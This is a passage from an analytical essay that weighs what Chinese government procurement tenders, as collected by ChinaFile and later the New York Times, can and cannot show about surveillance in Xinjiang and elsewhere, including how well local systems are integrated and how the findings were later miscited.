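But ChinaFile reports that the checkpoints found throughout Xinjiang do not appear elsewhere, and that "convenience police stations", which are small monitoring outposts, exist only in Xinjiang and Tibet. According to Byler's article for ChinaFile, Xinjiang has more than 7,700 of these stations, about one for every 3,400 residents. The authorities also hired 90,000 police contractors in early 2017.

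Surveillance in Xiqiao and Xinjiang differs in its methods as well as its targets. A person can walk past a camera in Xiqiao without noticing it. At a checkpoint in Xinjiang, people may have to stop, present an ID card, face a scanner and hand over their phone. Checkpoints can also make the cameras more effective by supplying clear photographs of people whose identity the police already know. Officials in Shawan hoped to use such images to train their tracking system.

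Xinjiang probably uses far more staff and checkpoints because the government there wants to watch entire ethnic groups, not a few thousand individuals. The result is still a different kind of system, so ChinaFile's argument holds up well for cameras and software but is less convincing for surveillance in Xinjiang as a whole.

Authorities outside Xinjiang also target whole groups. The International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, argues that grid management in Tibet first focused on individuals whom the government considered a problem, and has since expanded to potentially cover all Tibetans and all Uighurs. Police in Beijing who want software to pick out Uighurs are targeting people by ethnicity. The comparison between Xinjiang and the rest of China depends heavily on Shawan, because so few Xinjiang notices survive in the dataset. If officials removed the most revealing documents,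 the remaining ones would make the region look more like the rest of China than it is.

### Separate systems and attempts to connect them

ChinaFile describes Chinese surveillance as an "unfinished patchwork". No single database holds all the data, and local governments commission their systems separately, so even a sophisticated tracking system may lose a person who crosses a county line. The problem is worse because thousands of agencies make purchases and a single bureaucracy can have many databases. The Ministry of Public Security and its branches have several, including separate ones for fugitives and for the "floating population" of people living away from their registered homes.

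Chen and Greitens (2022), in *Information capacity and social order*, also identify poor integration between bureaucracies as a central problem for Chinese officials, who call the results "information islands". They argue that officials adopted high-tech platforms to solve it, while most research had focused on how the state collects information.

The tenders contain plenty of evidence of efforts to share surveillance information. In 2019 Beijing sought to complete a city-wide Sharp Eyes platform for about 200,000 cameras, expandable to one million. The platform would let government departments use one another's footage, and would store it for at least 30 days and some of it for up to 90. In Gansu, police wanted officers at the provincial, city and county levels to have access to the same information. The number of awarded bid notices with terms such as "video sharing" increased every year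 through 2019.

A request for a sharing platform, however, shows that officials wanted to connect their systems but had not fully done so when they wrote the tender. A description of equipment already in use is more informative. *上海市公安局信息化项目用户需求*, an undated requirements document from the Shanghai Public Security Bureau, describes an existing system that gathers video from the bureau's branches and shares it with the municipal Sharp Eyes platform. The bureau wanted new hardware partly to link this system with the Ministry of Public Security. By the bureau's own account, then, systems within Shanghai were already fairly well integrated.

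Experts disagree about how much the gaps matter. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ChinaFile that there was "a bit of chaos" but "also a lot of standardization". Hoffman expected these projects to take years or decades, and thought that China scholars often overestimated the technical difficulties. Hoffman also thought researchers should look at the technology companies, which have formed alliances to set common standards. The tenders offer some support for this, since many from around the country require equipment to follow shared protocols. Shared protocols make it easier to connect two systems later, but the offices running them still have to agree to share their data.

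Wang was more cautious, saying that Human Rights Watch had documented purchases for "Police Cloud" systems, meant to combine data at the provincial level, but knew much less about "whether or not the integration has happened". This seems the safest reading of the tenders. Hoffman may well be right about the direction of change, but a list of planned connections doesn't show how many of them work.

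Charles Rollet of IPVM, a website that tests and reports on video surveillance, called Chinese surveillance "very centralized" and "police-driven" compared with France and the United States, where police have less direct access to private cameras. Surveillance can be centralized in this sense and still be a patchwork, because a Chinese police bureau could have live access to every hotel camera in its county but no access to cameras in the next county.

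Rollet also thought that portraying China in 2020 as an Orwellian surveillance state was "inaccurate and silly", but that "it could be reality down the line". In 2025 The Asian Reporter cited analysts who believed China had more cameras than the rest of the world combined, or roughly one for every two people, though the number of cameras does not settle the disagreement about integration.

### From a request to a working system

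A finished project can differ a good deal from what the tender requested. The Shawan study, for example, called for 77 convenience police stations, but Byler found evidence in local media reports and job advertisements of 42 built in 2017. More may have been built later, but reading the study as a description of the county in 2017 would overstate the number by more than 80 percent.

Technical requirements are targets for a supplier, and a notice does not show that any product met them in practice. According to ChinaFile, a notice from Liaoning province required equipment that could recognise over a hundred makes of car and thousands of sub-brands, with 97 percent certainty by day and 93 percent at night. Cahn adds that companies competing for government contracts probably exaggerate the accuracy and predictive power of their products. Officials may therefore have asked for capabilities that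 existed mainly in sales material, especially when they wanted software to predict terrorism.

ChinaFile sometimes claims more than tenders can show. Its summary describes China's surveillance capabilities as the world's most "agile, invasive, and omnipresent". That may be true, but proving it would require evidence of how well the systems work and a comparison with other countries, and tenders from one country provide neither.

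Even when an arrest is public, it is hard to find evidence that surveillance systems led to it. In February 2020 the authorities detained Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights advocate who had been in hiding for nearly two months. He had not used a cell phone in that time, but he had sometimes gone outside to exercise and eat. Facial recognition could have helped the authorities find him, but nobody outside the police could say whether it did. Wang told ChinaFile that looking for proof that such systems led to a particular arrest was "like trying to find a needle in the sea".

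## How later reporting checked the findings and how others cited them

A tender can't show whether anyone built the system it describes. ChinaFile published two follow-ups within about two months of the original investigation, and The New York Times published a series in June 2022. These reports differ in how much evidence they add beyond the tenders.

### Monitoring online opinion

In ChinaFile's *Message Control*, published on 20 December 2020, Batke and Ohlberg applied their method to software and services for tracking what people write online. They collected 3,108 notices dated from January 2007 to August 2020, including 1,271 awards. About 600 notices, or 19 percent, had attachments, roughly twice the share in the surveillance dataset.

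This time they did not use a list of purchasers. According to ChinaFile's methodology, a notice qualified if its title or the buyer's name contained a term related to public opinion or online commenting. Any agency could therefore appear, and the buyers included hospitals, universities, tax offices, the Export-Import Bank of China and a Beijing office that was organising a horticultural exhibition. Propaganda departments and related information centres bought most often, followed by the police. This suggests that a fixed list of likely purchasers can miss a good part of a market, although it does not prove that hospitals were also buying street cameras.

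The new notices also help explain why Chinese monitoring systems are so fragmented. In Beijing alone, about 40 Party and state offices had each sought their own system for following public opinion. In a 2016 directive, the State Council had told agencies at every level to set up such monitoring, and most cared mainly about public comments on their own work. Christian Göbel, a China scholar at the University of Vienna, told ChinaFile that propaganda officials compete with the police for promotions and so have little interest in helping them. The same rivalry could easily hinder the sharing of camera footage.

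The most extreme request came from the Beijing High People's Court, which in 2019 sought 10,000 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, and 20,000 on other websites. The accounts had to appear to belong to people in 40 cities, and at least 700 commenters had to be able to use them at once. Rachel Stern, a Berkeley law professor who studies Chinese courts' procurement notices, called the scale "unusual", so the court's request is a poor guide to what other offices bought.

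Most of this still shows only what officials wanted, but ChinaFile also found an example of the finished product. Li Wenliang, the doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" about COVID-19, died in February 2020. Within hours of the announcement, a company called Warming High-Tech was drafting a report on the online reaction for "relevant central authorities". It advised officials to acknowledge Li's contribution and to shut down rumors. The report shows that companies did this kind of work, but not that officials took the advice.

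### Following one project in Shawan

Darren Byler's article for ChinaFile, published on 30 December 2020, is a better test of the original findings because Byler followed a single plan from the tender onwards. On 11 December 2017, Shawan's police announced that they would pay Shenzhen Jiaxinjie Technology 105 million renminbi to build the county's surveillance system, almost exactly what the feasibility study had estimated. The police would then pay 17.7 million renminbi a year for ten years to maintain it.

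Maintenance would therefore cost 177 million renminbi, and the whole project 282 million, or about 1,400 renminbi per resident. Counting only the construction price would miss more than 60 percent of the total. The total would be lower if the yearly payments partly reimbursed the company for construction, as they do in some public-private partnerships.

Byler concluded from dozens of state media reports and further notices that the police had bought and begun using significant parts of the system. In 2019, the police said they needed to "debug" the system so that it would automatically identify every legal resident at checkpoints. So the checkpoints were operating by then but still failed to recognise some people, whom staff had to check by hand.

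The feasibility study assigned 50 of the 70 facial recognition cameras to mosques, but two of the town's mosques were demolished in early 2018. Any cameras meant for those two must have been installed elsewhere or not installed at all.

Byler also used satellite images of a large compound, probably a detention facility, that was built north of the town in 2019. Raphael Sperry, an architect, estimated that it could hold between 7,000 and 20,000 people. The images support Byler's account of mass detention in Shawan, but they can't show whether the cameras worked or led to anyone's arrest.

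To learn how such a system affects a person, Byler interviewed Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student and a member of the Hui, a Chinese Muslim group. In 2017, police in Zhou's hometown of Kuytun, 64 kilometres from Shawan, noticed that she had used a virtual private network to reach websites such as her university email. They held her for several months, then released her on condition that she stay in her neighbourhood. In the summer of 2019, Zhou scanned her ID card and looked into a camera at a shopping mall checkpoint outside her neighbourhood. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside.

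This is close to the kind of evidence Maya Wang had compared to a needle in the sea, because a named person could connect what happened to her with a particular surveillance system. But it happened in Kuytun, so it doesn't prove that Shawan's system could do the same. Zhou had also presented an ID card, so the alarm doesn't confirm her belief that the town's cameras could pick her out of a crowd.

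The evidence about suppliers is weaker. According to the feasibility study, the system would use Face++, an algorithm from the Chinese company Megvii. Megvii says it has done no business in Xinjiang except selling facial recognition registration systems that connect hotels to the police. Its denial is compatible with the award notice, which names Jiaxinjie as the contractor. Jiaxinjie may have chosen different software or obtained Megvii's through another company.

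Byler's article isn't fully independent of the original investigation, since ChinaFile published both and Batke provided research for it. This connection matters less because the interviews, images and state media reports could all have contradicted the tender.

### The New York Times series

The Times series is not fully independent of "State of Surveillance" and is best understood as a second team's work on a larger collection from the same source. ChinaFile provided some 100,000 procurement documents for the series and describes this research as building on "State of Surveillance". One of the reporters, Muyi Xiao, had also worked for ChinaFile, according to Bouchard's *New York Times Reporters Discuss Covering China’s Expanding Surveillance State*, an account of a talk at the Overseas Press Club of America.

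In 2020 ChinaFile named six places where authorities sought WiFi sniffers and said there were others. Drawing on a larger collection, *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reported that all 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions use phone trackers. These include WiFi sniffers and IMSI catchers, which collect the identifying numbers of nearby mobile phones. Police in one Guangdong county hoped their trackers would detect a Uyghur-to-Chinese dictionary app, a sign that the phone's owner was probably Uyghur.

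The reporters also found that at least 25 of the 31 provinces and regions had built large databases of male DNA by 2022. They traced the earliest effort to Henan in 2014. Fathers pass the Y chromosome to their sons with few changes, so one man's sample also reveals the profile of his male relatives over several generations. This can help police identify many men who never gave a sample.

A province counts on the map if it has even one buyer, as a county did in ChinaFile's count, so the map could look the same whether a province had ten phone trackers or ten thousand. The evidence for DNA collection is stronger than tenders alone, because Xiao also searched the Chinese internet for videos, and the series includes footage of officials taking samples.

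Police in Fujian estimated in the documents that they had 2.5 billion facial images in storage at any given time, or about 60 for each of the province's slightly more than 40 million residents. Cameras presumably record the same commuters repeatedly, and the total doesn't show how many of those faces the police could identify.

The reporters also found support for ChinaFile's view that the system was unfinished. In one document, the Ministry of Public Security complained that video surveillance still lacked analytical capabilities and that the data was not centralised. The New York Times called the new policing technologies "largely unproven" in the second article of the series.

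### Checking a camera in Fuzhou

Even one line of a tender can be hard to check. Qian and colleagues found that police in Fuzhou wanted to install a facial recognition camera in the lobby of a Days Inn, a franchise of an American hotel brand. The front desk manager told Qian's team that the lobby camera had no facial recognition and did not send video to the police network.

The tender and the manager's account could both be accurate, since the police may have dropped the location or the contractor may have installed an ordinary camera. The manager may also have been wrong, because facial recognition often runs on a server, not in the camera, and a front desk manager might not know where the video goes. An employee could also have good reasons not to discuss police equipment with a foreign newspaper.

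A contractor's list of installed cameras or a technical inspection of the hotel's network might show whether the lobby camera is connected to the police. Without either, one can say only that police wanted such a camera in the lobby, that the lobby has a camera, and that its connection to the police is disputed.

The police also demanded access to cameras inside a Sheraton hotel in Fuzhou. A spokeswoman for its parent company, Marriott International, confirmed that the local government had requested surveillance footage in 2019 and said that the company follows local regulations. Her statement only partly supports the tender, because a request for footage is different from a permanent live connection, and it does not show what the hotel handed over.

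Two hotels are far too few to estimate how often police got what they asked for. More checks would help, but reporters have had little chance to make them. Xiao's colleague Paul Mozur, whom China expelled in 2020, was working from Seoul. Bouchard reports that Xiao told the press club audience that the team had "very limited ground access".

### Evidence from police software and from Xinjiang

Researchers who study other government technology face the same problem. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, argue that procurement disclosures measure formal adoption better than daily use, so they looked for traces of AI-written text in more than 3,000 public documents from American and Chinese sources. That method can't show whether a police camera works, but the best evidence that a surveillance system is in use is likewise something people produce while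 using it.

*Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025), a newsletter article by journalists who used to work in China, examines a 2018 handbook on police data systems published by Tsinghua University. The handbook includes screenshots of an application used by police in Hunan province. Officers could follow a person's hotel stays and train and air travel in real time, and look up call and bank records. The software also warned them when "high risk" people arrived in their area.

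These functions closely resemble the modules that police in Harbin's Xiangfang district had asked for a year earlier. The screenshots make it more likely that such requests described real products and not just sales talk. They don't show how complete the data was, or how many forces had anything similar. NetAskari points out that many officers at the time lacked the training to enter data properly and that automated collection was still patchy.

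The journalists add that police sometimes found them surprisingly quickly on reporting trips to Xinjiang and other sensitive areas, and that undercover officers occasionally met them at the station or airport. This suggests that police could use travel records effectively, at least to track foreign reporters. It is much weaker evidence of how well they could track everyone else, since they had good reason to watch foreign reporters closely.

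There is less support for the idea that police software can predict crimes. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems from different countries, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police in Xinjiang use to combine personal data and identify supposed threats. Drawing on earlier investigations, they report that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determine whom the authorities detain. The technology for collecting the data is much more sophisticated than these rules.

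Police in Harbin may have obtained better software than this. But if one of the world's most intensive surveillance systems relied on simple rules, it would be unwise to assume that a district police bureau could forecast terrorism. Simple rules can still do harm. As Sania and colleagues argue, the combination of advanced surveillance and crude decisions is what makes mass detention possible. Their study synthesizes published sources, including some procurement notices, so it provides no new evidence from inside the platform.

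They also caution against taking too much comfort in ChinaFile's description of an "unfinished patchwork". They argue that misuse of licence plate cameras from Flock Safety, an American company, is hard to pin on anyone because the cameras belong to many different customers. Separate systems in China could likewise make it difficult for a person to find out who had watched them, even if they also made it harder for police to follow that person across the country.

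### New data and old data

Several later studies of Chinese surveillance use procurement records, but not all of them independently support ChinaFile's findings. *Dark Path* (2026), a paper on China's Belt and Road Initiative in El Salvador, lists two items from the Times series in its references, and these lead back to documents that ChinaFile supplied.

Beraja and colleagues collected and sorted their own contracts, so their finding that facial recognition purchases grew is an independent check on ChinaFile's work. Beraja and other co-authors also used contracts from the finance ministry's database in *AI-tocracy*, which links local unrest to purchases of the technology. Neither study can correct for notices that officials never posted.

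Researchers can also rely less on procurement notices by combining them with other documents. Recorded Future's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* (2022), for example, uses both procurement records and industry exhibition documents to study how Chinese police acquire American technology.

### How the spending figures changed

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) misstates one of ChinaFile's spending figures. It cites ChinaFile for the claim that Chinese governments spent $2.1 billion on surveillance cameras between 2016 and 2020. That figure covers only purchases that mentioned the Sharp Eyes campaign, and ChinaFile states in its summary that the figure excludes other surveillance projects. The campaign also spent some of the money on things other than cameras, such as video-sharing platforms.

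Karpa and colleagues cite the figure for their statement that the number of cameras had grown almost exponentially. A single total for several years can't support that, because it gives neither the number of cameras nor the change from year to year. The mistake matters little to their main argument, that data from state surveillance may help Chinese AI research. It would matter more in a paper comparing China's surveillance budget with another country's, because it makes Chinese spending look much too small.

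A second error overstated ChinaFile's findings on the cost of surveillance. An article on Sharp Eyes in the technology publication OneZero cited ChinaFile for the claim that surveillance had become a significant part of many cities' budgets. The article also appears on the website of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ChinaFile had compared budgets in only seven places and found that the burden varied. In Fengtai, it wrote, surveillance "didn't represent a massive outlay". Futurism then summarised the OneZero article in even stronger terms.

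| Source | Claim about local budgets | Zhoukou's surveillance spending in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaFile | The share varied among the places studied | Almost equal to the education budget |
| OneZero article on CSET's website | A "significant portion" of many cities' budgets | As much as education |
| Futurism | A "huge portion" of some cities' budgets | As much as education |

Later reports also described the evidence differently. ChinaFile had compared award notices with the published budgets of local bureaus. The OneZero article described the evidence as "contracts" from Zhoukou, and Futurism's summary called it "financial reports", which sounds more authoritative than either earlier description. Zhoukou's education figure was probably far too low from the start, so neither publication was to blame for it, but both repeated the comparison without the Fengtai example, which might have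 made readers question the figure.

The OneZero article also changed the claim about Megvii. Byler had written that Shawan's planned system would use Megvii's algorithm, but the article stated that Megvii had developed the facial recognition system itself. It included the company's denial.

Some short accounts were inaccurate, but Chik kept ChinaFile's finding that the system was fragmented and put the qualification "Not quite yet" in the headline.

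The page on CSET's website doesn't establish that the investigation influenced policy. CSET produces research for policymakers, but the page features a magazine article that quotes a CSET analyst, Dahlia Peterson, rather than a CSET study. The article's presence there doesn't show that CSET had checked the budget claim or that any official relied on it.
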